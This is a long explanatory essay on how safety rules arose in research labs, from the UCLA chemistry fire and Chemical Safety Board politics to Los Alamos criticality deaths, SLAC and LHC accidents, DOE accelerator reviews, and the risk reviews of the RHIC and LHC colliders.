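It is hard to tell whether laboratories have become safer. In 2011 the CSB found that no nationwide system tracked accidents and near misses in university laboratories, so there was no reliable baseline. In a 2013 survey by *Nature* and UCLA, 30 percent of 2,400 scientists said they had witnessed a laboratory injury that needed medical attention.

### Did the rules slow research down?

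Many scientists think safety rules reduce how much research they can do. About a fifth of those in the 2013 survey said the rules had hurt their productivity. Galasso and colleagues tested this belief by comparing what the University of California's chemists published before and after the fire.

They start with a simple model. A professor divides effort between research, r, and safety, s. The professor gains r from publications and loses δ(1 − s) from the danger of an accident, where δ is how costly an accident would be to the professor. The effort itself costs

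s²/2 + r²/2 + ρsr

The last term is the disputed one. If ρ is positive, time spent on safety makes research harder. If it is negative, safety helps research, perhaps because fewer accidents interrupt the work. The professor's best choice of research effort is

r = 1 − ρs

If new rules raise s from 0.2 to 0.4, research effort falls from 0.9 to 0.8 when ρ is 0.5 and stays the same when ρ is zero. The fire raised δ through the fear of prosecution, and it also raised the minimum s that the university would accept. A change in publications should therefore show the sign of ρ.

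The study covered 592 chemistry laboratories at the university from 2004 to 2017, excluding Harran's. Chemistry doctoral students sorted them into 512 "wet" laboratories, which handle chemicals or biological material, and 80 "dry" ones, which do theory and computing. The dry laboratories served as the comparison group because the new rules hardly affected them. The method, difference-in-differences, assumes that without the fire the two groups' output would have changed by the same amount.

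Before the end of 2008, the dry laboratories averaged about 6.3 papers a year each, and the wet ones about 0.3 fewer. Afterwards the dry laboratories averaged about 9.2. If the gap had stayed the same, the wet laboratories would have averaged about 8.9. They fell short of that by an estimated 0.28 papers a year, or about 3 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate for UCLA alone was smaller. For comparison, Galasso and colleagues cite earlier work that found a drop of about 15 percent after scientists unexpectedly lost equipment.

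This is good evidence against a large loss of output, but it doesn't prove that the rules had no downside. People may have maintained their output by working longer hours, and the 3 percent difference could be real even though it was statistically insignificant. More generous funding for wet laboratories could also have hidden a loss, though Galasso and colleagues found no relative change in the size of those laboratories, and national research funding grew faster in computer science than in chemistry.

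The fire's effect on the choice of materials at UCLA was concentrated in the eight wet laboratories, out of 42, that had relied most on dangerous chemicals. Compared with the change at the other wet laboratories, these eight published 1.17 fewer papers a year involving such chemicals after the fire than before it, though wet laboratories as a whole did not publish less of this work. Most of the drop was in papers involving flammable chemicals. The eight also became less likely to use dangerous compounds that were new to UCLA, but their overall research subjects did not change much.

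Eight laboratories is a small sample. Galasso and colleagues picked them because they used dangerous chemicals unusually heavily before the fire, so some decline was likely anyway, as happens with any group chosen at a peak. The timing is evidence that this doesn't explain the whole decline. A simple return to normal should have come early and lasted, but the drop in flammable chemicals was largest in 2013 and 2014, just after the university's settlement, and faded after 2015.

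The study counts papers and the chemicals they mention, not fires or injuries, so these findings don't show whether the rules prevented accidents. Using fewer flammable chemicals should reduce the chance of a fire, but a laboratory can also have an accident with a chemical it has used for years. The study also can't separate the effect of the new rules from the effect of fear, since both began soon after Sangji's death. Safety officers told Galasso and colleagues that many professors were "terrified". Professors might take the same rules less seriously at a university that adopted them before any death.

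### The Chemical Safety Board in 2026

The CSB, which has a budget of $14 million, is investigating one of the deadliest American workplace accidents in decades. On 26 May 2026 a tank at the Nippon Dynawave paper mill in Longview, Washington, failed and released about 900,000 gallons of caustic liquid, killing 11 people. Ten months earlier a contractor had inspected the tank and rated it "not fit for continued service" unless the company corrected the faults, according to an update from the Board (Rush, 2026, *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure*). The contractor found large areas below the minimum safe thickness again in October and February. The company neither repaired the tank nor took it out of use. The Board has not yet determined the cause, but the inspections show that documenting a hazard does little unless someone has to act on it.

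President Trump has proposed closing the CSB in six budgets. The White House says that the agency's independence from the president is unconstitutional and that it duplicates the work of OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) (Sherwood, 2026, *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*). The CSB's staff reply that no other federal agency investigates chemical disasters. The Texas Tech case supports them to some extent, because one of the Board's main findings there concerned a gap in OSHA's own standard, and a regulator has little incentive to publicise gaps in its own rules. The Board still criticises other agencies' rules, and in May it opposed the administration's attempt to roll back newer rules on chemical disasters (Coming Clean, 2026, *Federal Chemical Safety Board Sends Warning on Trump Disaster Policy*).

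Congress has so far refused to close the agency. A House bill would cut its funding to $8 million for the 2027 budget year, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies Summary*. A stopgap law extends current federal spending until 11 December, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*.

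A shortage of members could stop the Board's work even if its funding continues. Only two of its five seats are filled, and Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board's effectiveness* reports that both terms expire in February 2027. A single remaining member could approve a budget but not an investigation report or a safety recommendation, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The CSB's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026). The Board's investigations usually take six to 18 months, so the Longview report might not be ready until November 2027, when the Board may have no members to approve it.

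## Nuclear and accelerator laboratories: rules for hazards to workers

The US government's nuclear laboratories at first worked as informally as a university chemistry department, and later adopted some of the strictest start-up reviews in science. Los Alamos changed one dangerous procedure after two deaths there. The review system for American particle accelerators comes more from the rules for nuclear reactors than from any accident at an accelerator.

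### Two deaths at Los Alamos

Physicists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, needed to know how much plutonium would sustain a chain reaction. When a plutonium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. In a small piece of plutonium, so many neutrons escape that the reaction dies out. A reflector, a layer of material that bounces neutrons back, lets fewer escape. The physicists built up the reflector around the plutonium by hand and watched a counter to see how close they were to criticality, the point at which the reaction sustains itself.

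Let k be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. While k is below one, a single fission leads to a chain of 1/(1 − k) fissions on average, counting the first. That is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999, so the last pieces of reflector have far more effect than the early ones. Once k rises slightly above one, the reaction in a plutonium core can multiply many times within a hundredth of a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react, so someone whose hand slips receives much of the dose before they can react.

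The physicist Robert Wilson saw the danger of stacking material by hand before anyone died. APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014) recounts an experiment in which colleagues were stacking cubes this way. When someone turned the counter back on, it lit up immediately, and Wilson believed a few more cubes could have made the stack lethal. He complained angrily to the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, but had to leave the next day for the Trinity bomb test and did not pursue the complaint. Hand stacking continued, and Wilson later thought he might have saved two lives by persisting.

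On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was building a reflector of tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium core. He dropped a brick onto the core, and it went critical. He died of radiation poisoning less than a month later.

Nine months after that accident, on 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell over the same core, using a screwdriver to keep it from closing. The screwdriver slipped. Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident* quotes an account in which a man named Cleary saw a "blue light" and felt a wave of heat. Slotin pulled the assembly apart with his hands, and the men drove to the infirmary in "escape cars". He died nine days later. The staff had apparently thought about an accident, since they had escape cars, but driving away could do little about a dose received in an instant.

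The Atomic Energy Commission's *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* (1971) records about 10^16 fissions in Daghlian's accident, which would release roughly enough energy to bring a litre of water to the boil. Slotin's accident involved about a third as many. Neither accident was an explosion, and the commission listed no physical damage for either.

Physicists had started working by hand because of wartime urgency, but that does not explain why they continued, since both accidents happened after Japan announced its surrender. Los Alamos began running these experiments by remote control, with the staff at a distance, only after Slotin's accident. Oak Ridge and later Hanford, two other government nuclear sites, put theirs in shielded cells.

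Physicists still misjudged how close they were to criticality, but remote operation protected people even from mistakes nobody had predicted. In 1952 a calculation error caused an accidental chain reaction at Los Alamos, and in 1968 a uranium solution at Oak Ridge unexpectedly went critical in a shielded area. *Criticality Accidents*, a summary of the commission's experience, counts 14 such accidents during experiments and only two deaths in laboratories, Daghlian's and Slotin's.

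### The electrical arc at Stanford

Particle accelerators use electric fields to speed up beams of particles, and the beams can produce dangerous radiation. But two of the best-documented accelerator accidents began with electrical faults that did not involve a beam.

The first was at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC), which Stanford University runs for the US Department of Energy (DOE). On 11 October 2004 a supervisor told David Simon, a contractor's electrician, to fit a circuit breaker in a live 480-volt panel. Simon wore a short-sleeved shirt of cotton and polyester and used an uninsulated screwdriver. A labourer, untrained for the task, stood behind him with a broom to push him clear if he got a shock. As Simon pressed on a screw that would not catch, a metal bar probably bent towards another live part, and an arc formed. The arc set fire to his clothes and burned about half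 his body. He spent six weeks in hospital, according to Stanford Magazine's *SLAC Restarts After Accident*.

Unlike UCLA before its laboratory fire, SLAC already had rules that would have stopped the job if followed. They required a written hazard analysis before the work and a permit for working on live equipment, but nobody had completed either. DOE's *Type A Accident Investigation* (2004) found that every manager above the supervisor saw no need to keep the panel live and would have refused permission. At least three people directly involved knew enough to stop the work but did not.

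The investigators attributed this partly to pressure to keep the accelerator running. SLAC competed with other laboratories for DOE money and stressed its scientific mission to win it. By the time that message reached the supervisor, it had become "just get the job done". The contractor's workers were well paid and had to satisfy SLAC's supervisor to keep their places, which gave them a reason to take risks.

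The timing may also have made people reluctant to switch anything off. Electricians had started the job in August, during a 12-week maintenance shutdown, but stopped when they found a faulty connection. The shutdown ended on 1 October. By the day of the accident the accelerator was running in preparation for its restart, according to Physics Today's *After Serious Accident, SLAC Experiments Remain Shut Down*.

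SLAC had known about the problem for months. In July, its safety team had examined 31 permits for live electrical work and found that 23 lacked the necessary justification and 19 were missing required information. The DOE investigators saw no sense of urgency in SLAC's response. The review probably understated the problem, because it covered only jobs with permits, and Simon's job had none.

DOE had investigated an injury from a fall at SLAC in January 2003. Firehouse's *Worker Burned in Fire at California's Stanford Linear Accelerator Center* (2004), a news report published the day after the burn accident, nevertheless repeated a description of that accident as SLAC's first serious injury in four decades.

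SLAC's director shut down every accelerator on the day of the accident, and the laboratory received permission to resume in January 2005. The investigators mostly asked SLAC to enforce existing rules and train people to follow them. They also told DOE's local office to use its contractual powers, which included stopping work and withholding money.

Enforcing the paperwork was necessary but did not end such accidents. On 27 December 2022, another SLAC electrician was severely injured at a 12,470-volt installation while checking that the power was off. This time the crew had an approved work plan, according to *IR2 Electrical Arc Flash Injury Incident* (2023), a notice from DOE's incident-reporting system, ORPS. DOE's *OES 2025-03* (2025) reports that the electrician touched an exposed live part.

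### Helium in the collider tunnel

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a 27-kilometre ring at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. A badly made electrical joint most likely caused its failure in September 2008. This was a much more ordinary problem than the one some people had feared before the LHC started, which was that it could destroy the Earth.

The LHC's magnets are superconducting, which means that liquid helium keeps their coils cold enough to carry current without resistance. On 19 September engineers were testing the magnets at high current. A joint between two of them probably had a resistance of about 200 billionths of an ohm, while test joints made from standard parts had 10 or less. The heat a joint produces is the current squared times the resistance:

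P = I²R

At an illustrative current of 10,000 amperes, the bad joint would produce 20 watts of heat and a good one at most 1 watt. Even 20 watts can warm a joint enough to stop it superconducting. The resistance then rises sharply, and the metal heats up and melts. At the LHC, an electric arc formed and punctured the vessel that held the helium.

Trant (2009) told colleagues at CERN, in *First Outcome of the Task Force on Safety of Personnel*, that about two tonnes of helium had escaped in two minutes. The pressure broke open a ventilation door. Near the break, the gas moved at about five metres a second, roughly four times as fast as people evacuate a tunnel. Helium displaces air, and the task force concluded that lack of oxygen, and probably also cold, had made some 640 metres of tunnel a "death area". More than six hours later, air leaving the tunnel was still only 11 percent oxygen, about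 half the normal share.

The tunnel was closed for the test, and CERN reported that nobody had been at risk. Its director general, Robert Aymar, called the incident "unforeseen", which was only partly true. CERN had not predicted this failure, but it had studied how leaking helium would spread as early as 1999, and closing the tunnel protected people whatever the cause of the leak. The break was also about halfway along its section of the tunnel, which helped keep the helium away from neighbouring areas. Afterwards CERN imposed access restrictions that "went much beyond the previously agreed rules" (Roy, 2009, *Consequences for safety of personnel following S34*).

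The accident affected about 50 main magnets and contaminated around a kilometre of beam pipe. Coupard, Foraz and Grillot, in *First LHC Shutdown*, describe the repairs and changes:

- CERN replaced or repaired the damaged magnets and a few suspect ones elsewhere.
- It improved the electronics that detect a magnet losing its superconductivity, and added relief valves to let helium out before the pressure built up.
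- It strengthened the magnets' anchoring, altered the ventilation doors and sealed the experimental caverns off from the tunnel.
- It closed neighbouring sections as well during tests above 1,000 amperes. Testing one of the eight sections could close half the ring.

CERN also asked a panel of experts, nearly all from outside the daily repair work, to review the restart in advance. In CERN's *Risk Panel Report* (2009), they warned that the repair schedule was very aggressive and urged managers to put quality first. They accepted running at 5 TeV per beam for up to a year, which would store half as much energy in the magnets as the design energy of 7 TeV. CERN restarted the machine late in 2009 and used only 3.5 TeV per beam in its first long run. The panel defined an unacceptable risk as anything that could stop the LHC for more than half a year. That is a sensible standard for protecting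 an expensive machine, but it would not count a worker's death unless the death also caused a long stoppage.

### How DOE reviews an accelerator

DOE's rules cover its own accelerators, so they do not apply to CERN. DOE's *Safety of Accelerators* (2026) sets out the current version. The organisation that runs a laboratory under contract must do four things:

1. Write a safety assessment. The laboratory lists the hazards and separates those specific to the accelerator from ordinary ones that other safety rules cover. For the specific ones, it describes the risk with and without precautions. PPPL's *NSTX-U and Accelerator Safety* (2025) names two for a fusion experiment at Princeton, radiation from fusion reactions and a lack of oxygen if very cold gas leaks.
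2. Define a safety envelope, the limits within which the machine may run and the precautions that must be in place. At Princeton these precautions are shielding, controlled access and oxygen alarms. DOE must approve the envelope, and operators must immediately stop any activity that violates it.
3. Hold a readiness review. Before the first beam tests or routine operation, independent reviewers check that the equipment, staff and procedures are ready. The laboratory must fix any problem that they identify as needing a solution before the start.
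4. Review changes and surprises. If a planned change would go beyond the envelope, or brings a hazard that the envelope does not adequately cover, DOE must approve it first. If staff discover such a hazard while the machine is running, they must suspend the affected work at once.

If the envelope allows a beam of 100 kilowatts and physicists want 120, they need DOE's approval before they raise the power. If they find a gap in the shielding that nobody had assessed, they stop the affected work and then assess the gap. DOE calls both situations "unreviewed safety issues". Under a rule like this, the students at Texas Tech would have needed approval before making a hundred times the usual limit of explosive.

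The system would probably not have prevented Simon's injury, because a 480-volt panel is an ordinary hazard that other rules cover. When he was hurt, SLAC had already checked all the accelerator's systems and found them working, according to SLAC's *NLCTA Restart Validation Report* (2005).

### What came from reactors and what came from accidents

The safety assessment, the envelope and the readiness review were all in an order that DOE issued in November 1992, twelve years before Simon's accident. *Safety of Department of Energy accelerators* (1994) explains that the order was meant to make accelerators about as safe as reactors and nuclear processing plants, but with less rigid rules. The accelerator rules closely resemble those for DOE's nuclear facilities, where an official permits a start only after the contractor and DOE have both reviewed readiness and the urgent findings have been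 resolved, according to DOE's *Grant Approval to Start or Restart Operations* (2000).

The rule on unreviewed changes also has a nuclear counterpart, the "unreviewed safety question". A 1994 list of the order's key requirements did not include the rule on changes, but the accelerator rules included it by 2011.

Reactor licensing deals mainly with harm to people outside the site, and the accelerator rules also cover such harm. A more senior DOE official must approve the envelope if a plausible accident could expose someone at the site boundary to more than one rem, about three years' worth of natural background radiation.

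The accidents led to more specific changes. The deaths at Los Alamos led to remote operation, Simon's burns to stricter enforcement of electrical rules, and the helium release to new valves and larger closed areas at CERN. However, the Chernobyl reactor disaster may have influenced the 1992 order, which was part of a wider tightening of DOE's safety programmes that began around 1988, two years after the disaster. The dates alone are weak evidence of a link.

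### Fewer approvals since August 2026

DOE has given up some of its power over accelerator start-up. DOE's *Safety of Accelerator Facilities* (2011) required the department's local manager to approve both the first beam tests and routine operation. The order of 5 August 2026 only requires the laboratory to inform that manager beforehand. Independent reviewers must still check readiness, but the laboratory arranges the review and decides whether to go ahead.

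DOE also no longer approves each laboratory's procedure for handling unreviewed changes, which it did under the 2022 order. Moore (2023), in *Department of Energy (DOE) Order 420.2D, Safety of Accelerators, Implementation Plan Approval*, accepted Oak Ridge's plan for following the 2022 order. The plan brought a small test accelerator and other low-energy devices under the rules for the first time. The 2026 order exempts accelerators of up to 10 MeV from the main requirements, so those requirements appear to no longer cover these devices.

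The changes belong to a programme that has revised or cancelled about 58 DOE directives so that staff can spend less time on duplicated procedures. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) states that this does not weaken DOE's commitment to safety standards. DOE keeps its most important power, since no machine covered by the main requirements may run without an approved envelope. But an envelope is a document, so a laboratory can have a good one while its alarms are unfinished or its operators untrained. The readiness review exists to find such problems, and the final decision on whether to fix them now belongs to a manager under pressure to produce data.

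The new order binds a laboratory only when the order is in the laboratory's contract. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* lists the new order from 18 August 2026. Laboratories with the old order in their contracts must follow it until DOE changes those contracts.

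## Particle colliders: reviews of disasters that had never happened

Physicists have also reviewed experiments before any accident, to check whether they could end the world. Nobody would survive such an accident to write safety rules afterward. The best-known reviews concern two particle colliders, machines that accelerate two beams of particles and crash them into each other. But physicists first considered the risk while building the atomic bomb.

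### Setting fire to the air

Physicists on the wartime bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. At very high temperatures, nitrogen nuclei in the air collide hard enough to react and release energy. That energy might heat the neighbouring air until its nitrogen reacted too, and so on around the planet.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, three physicists on the project, compared how fast the reactions would heat a region of air with how fast the region would lose energy, mostly as radiation from its electrons. The reactions could spread only if the heating was faster. Where the physicists did not know a quantity, they assumed a dangerous value. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, according to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Their report records this reasoning, but it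 is dated 1946, the year after the first bomb test, so it could not have influenced the decision to carry out the test.

The physicists mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. They recommended further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had decided not to go ahead with a test if the chance of global catastrophe was more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) found no basis for such a figure in the 1946 report. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his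 head" and that it was "far, far too large". If Buck's account is accurate, Compton had at least set a limit on acceptable risk, which later reviewers declined to do.

The calculation showed foresight, but it was not prospective review, because the people checking the danger were also working on the bomb. Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory made a similar check of the Bevalac, an accelerator it created in 1974 to study dense nuclear matter. According to *Disaster Scenarios at Nuclear Accelerators*, an internal committee considered whether the Bevalac might produce a hypothetical form of matter that could destroy the Earth. The committee thought this was a remote possibility and recommended proceeding.

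### Brookhaven, 1999

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, smashes gold nuclei together. In 1999, just before it started up, some people worried that it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm them in a published comment, but he also raised the possibility of a disaster caused by strangelets, which he called "not plausible". *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law review article, traces the strangelet controversy to his comment.

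Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark, the particles that make up protons and neutrons. A strangelet would be a small lump of matter that also contained many quarks of a third kind, the strange quark. Nobody has ever observed one. If a strangelet were long-lived and negatively charged, it could attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it had converted the whole Earth into strange matter.

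On 18 July the *Sunday Times* in London reported that the collider might produce black holes and strange matter. According to Physics World, Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, announced the next day that responsible scientists had already concluded there was "no chance" of disaster. That month he also convened a committee to write a comprehensive report on the question.

The committee's members were Robert Jaffe and Wit Busza of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek, who was reviewing a scenario he had already dismissed in print. Physics Today's *Experts dismiss doomsday scenarios for RHIC* describes all four as particle physicists. Marburger asked them to gather "the arguments that address the safety" of each scenario into one report, but did not give them the authority to decide whether to run the machine.

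On 16 August, before the committee had reported, about 500 employees celebrated the official start of operations, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *First RHIC End-of-Run Party* (1999). The committee's report, dated 28 September, found no reason for delay. Brookhaven also had a competitive reason to avoid one. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that a delay could have benefited CERN, which was planning similar experiments. The review was still finished before the main collisions began in 2000.

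### The Large Hadron Collider, 2003 and 2008

Years before the LHC was ready, CERN's managers commissioned a report on it because they expected the questions that Brookhaven had faced. The report, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003), had six authors, only one of whom worked at CERN. It found no basis for any conceivable threat.

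In 2008, as the LHC's start approached, two men sued in Hawaii to stop it, Physics World reported. CERN's managers asked a second group to update the 2003 report. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) reached the same conclusion with stronger arguments, but four of its five authors worked in CERN's own theory division.

The president of the CERN Council, the member states' governing body, then asked for an independent opinion, which came from the laboratory's Scientific Policy Committee of 20 outside scientists. Five of them, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, examined the work in detail, and the committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* fully endorsed it. Another of the five, Peter Braun-Munzinger, was independent of CERN's management but not of the safety argument, because he had co-written calculations that the Brookhaven committee used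 to argue that strangelets would be extremely rare.

The Council could presumably have stopped the LHC, but the scientists who wrote and checked the reports could only advise. On 5 September CERN (2008) quoted its director general calling any suggestion of risk "pure fiction". The helium release that wrecked part of the machine happened two weeks later.

### Counting nature's collisions

The main argument that colliders are safe is that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays are particles that arrive from space, some with far more energy than any collider can produce. If collisions like the LHC's could destroy a planet or a star, cosmic rays should have destroyed a great many by now.

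A cosmic ray needs about 10^17 electronvolts to match the LHC, roughly 14,000 times the energy of one LHC proton. It needs so much more because it hits a stationary target, and most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. Ellis and colleagues multiplied the measured rate of such rays by the Earth's surface area and its age:

5 × 10^-14 per cm² per second × 5 × 10^18 cm² × 1.4 × 10^17 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^22

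The LHC was expected to produce about 2 × 10^17 collisions in its two largest detectors over their planned lives. Cosmic rays have already put the Earth through the equivalent of roughly 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The Sun, with 10,000 times the surface area, has been through about a billion.

Ellis and colleagues did not turn these counts into a probability, but the rule of three gives an upper limit. After 100,000 programmes without a disaster, the upper limit on the risk from one more programme is 3/100,000, or one in about 33,000. That is far too high when the harm is the loss of the Earth. The Sun's record lowers the limit to about one in 330 million, and counting all the stars in the visible universe lowers it to about 3 × 10^-31.

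### Speed and trapping

These limits hold only if a cosmic ray's collision is as dangerous as the collider's. It may not be, because anything created when a cosmic ray hits the Moon keeps moving very fast, while two beams that meet head-on can create something almost at rest.

A fast strangelet would probably break up against other nuclei before it could stop and start growing. The Moon might therefore have survived billions of years of strangelets even if a slow one could destroy it. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues tried to allow for this in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the revised version of the Brookhaven report. They estimated that about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei had occurred on the Moon's surface, then assumed that only one strangelet in a million would survive being slowed down. That left 10^22 effective tests, compared with 2 × 10^11 gold collisions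 expected in ten years at RHIC. Dividing the number of RHIC collisions by the number of effective tests gives a limit of 2 × 10^-11, or one in 50 billion.

The limit depends heavily on which lunar collisions count as a fair comparison.

| Collisions on the Moon | Effective tests | Upper limit on the risk from RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator | 10^22 | 1 in 50 billion |
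| Very heavy nuclei on iron, at the same lower energy | 10^17 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10^16 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10^11 | No limit |

Jaffe and colleagues preferred the limit of one in 50 billion because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies. But the Moon's survival sets no limit for someone who insists on matching both the energy and the heavy nuclei. Kent points out that at these limits the Moon would still have had a 37 percent chance of surviving, so a 95 percent confidence limit would be about three times weaker.

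Three other physicists, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, considered slow strangelets that might form in space when two cosmic rays collide nearly head-on. Stars would sweep up these strangelets while forming and later be destroyed by them in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see too few supernovae for this to happen often. From this, the physicists derived an upper limit of 2 × 10^-8, or one in 50 million, on the chance of a disaster during ten years of running RHIC.

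This argument also has a gap, because a strangelet might last long enough to stop in the ground at Brookhaven, which takes about a ten-millionth of a second, yet decay long before a star could form around it. The lunar argument would still apply to such strangelets unless they also always formed nearly at rest relative to the collision.

Jaffe and colleagues thought this combination highly contrived, but admitted that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". They relied mainly on theory. For a disaster to happen, small strangelets would have to be long-lived and negatively charged, both of which they thought unlikely, and a collision would have to produce one at over a trillion degrees, which they compared to making an ice cube in a furnace.

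The concern about black holes is that one could become trapped inside the Earth. The 1999 committee dismissed them because gravity at RHIC would be too weak to form them by a factor of 10^22. Within a few years, theorists were discussing black holes at the LHC, because gravity might become much stronger at very short distances if space has extra dimensions. The 2003 group relied on Hawking radiation, which should make small black holes evaporate almost at once, but no experiment has detected it directly.

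The 2008 reviewers therefore asked what would happen if each reassurance failed:

- If black holes did not evaporate, most of those made by cosmic rays would carry an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped billions of them, and both are still here.
- If the black holes were neutral as well as stable, fast ones could pass straight through the Earth, while slow ones from the LHC might stay. But white dwarfs and neutron stars, the very dense remains of dead stars, would trap even fast ones.
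- If trapped black holes could consume the Earth quickly, they would have consumed those dense stars much sooner. Astronomers can see white dwarfs that are too old for this to be true. If the black holes grew slowly, the Earth would last for billions of years anyway.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) criticises physicists for adopting new safety arguments whenever new theory undermined the old ones. Reviewers should change their arguments when they find a weakness, and the 2008 version is much better than the 1999 one. But the 1999 committee had sounded just as sure, so its confidence was a poor guide to whether its argument would last. The Scientific Policy Committee warned that the white dwarf argument would need more work before anyone applied it to much more powerful colliders.

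### What survivors can learn

Reasoning from the Earth's survival has another problem. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous the universe is, because nobody is left to observe a destroyed one. If disasters had destroyed 999 of every 1,000 inhabited planets, the people on the remaining one would see no such disaster in their planet's history and might conclude that disasters were impossible.

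The solution is to look at objects whose destruction would not have killed the observers. Tegmark and Bostrom cite the other planets and very old stars, none of which has turned into a black hole or strange matter. This works for most of the feared disasters, but not for vacuum decay, in which empty space would collapse into a different state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything, so nobody could see it happen elsewhere and survive.

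Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's formation date to limit the risk of vacuum decay. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, later than many other habitable planets. If decay struck each region of space about once every billion years, forming five billion years later would reduce the chance that a planet's region was still intact by a factor of e^5, or about 150. Most observers would then live on early planets. Humans live on a fairly late one, so Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that such disasters happen at most about once in a billion years. They assumed that natural collisions are at least 1,000 times more likely to cause one than an accelerator is, which limited the annual risk from accelerators to 10^-12.

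Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* argues that a planet's date of formation usually reveals nothing about the danger. A strangelet cannot destroy a planet that does not exist yet, so planets that formed late did not survive any extra years of danger. This is right for strangelets and black holes, but it seems not to apply to vacuum decay, which could destroy a region of space before any planet formed there. Kent's other objection affects the final figure more, because on the Brookhaven committee's most cautious assumptions the factor of 1,000 shrinks to ten, which would raise the annual limit to 10^-10.

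### How small is small enough?

In the first version of the Brookhaven report, the committee put an upper limit of about one in 10,000 on the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth, and called this "a comfortable margin of error". Kent objected, and in the revised version the committee removed the phrase, tightened its calculations and said that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable.

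Kent thought that somebody should decide, and suggested starting with expected deaths, the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. About six billion people were alive at the time, so the limit derived from supernovae gives

2 × 10^-8 × 6 × 10^9 = 120

Multiplying the committee's weakest numerical limit, one in 100,000, by the world's population gives 60,000 expected deaths. The same calculation with Compton's figure of three in a million and the world's population in 1945 gives about 7,000.

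De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. Kent asked in return whether anyone would allow RHIC to run if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people. He thought nobody would, and people are normally more averse to a small chance of a huge loss than to a certain smaller loss with the same expected value. Kent's question is a good one because it accounts for the benefits of the research, which would be the same in either case.

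Kent also compared the limits with British policy on nuclear waste, which rejected any risk above one in a million a year of killing perhaps five people. The world's population is about a billion times larger than five, so a consistent policy would require a risk of global catastrophe well below 10^-15 a year. The supernova limit works out at 2 × 10^-9 a year, about two million times higher. Counting future generations would make the standard even stricter.

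The figure of 120 deaths comes from an upper limit on the risk, so it does not mean that RHIC was likely to kill 120 people. Kent agreed that the true risk was zero if current physics was right. He asked only whether the astronomical evidence was reassuring enough on its own, as both groups of physicists had originally suggested. He did not assess the theoretical arguments, which the Brookhaven committee considered sufficient.

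Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven considered a looser standard, under which an experiment is acceptable if it is less likely than a large asteroid to cause extinction. Kent put the asteroid risk at around 10^-9 a year, so the supernova limit would narrowly fail to show that RHIC met even this standard. He also disputed the principle, arguing that an industry that kills 10,000 bystanders a year is not excused by the fact that everyone eventually dies of something.

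### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a tiny calculated risk is only as good as the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed this in a formula. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". A safety report provides only P(X|A), the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a one in 1,000 chance of disaster:

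P(X) = (10^-9 × 0.999) + (10^-3 × 10^-3) ≈ 1.001 × 10^-6

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Refining the original calculation to lower its estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion would hardly change the total risk.

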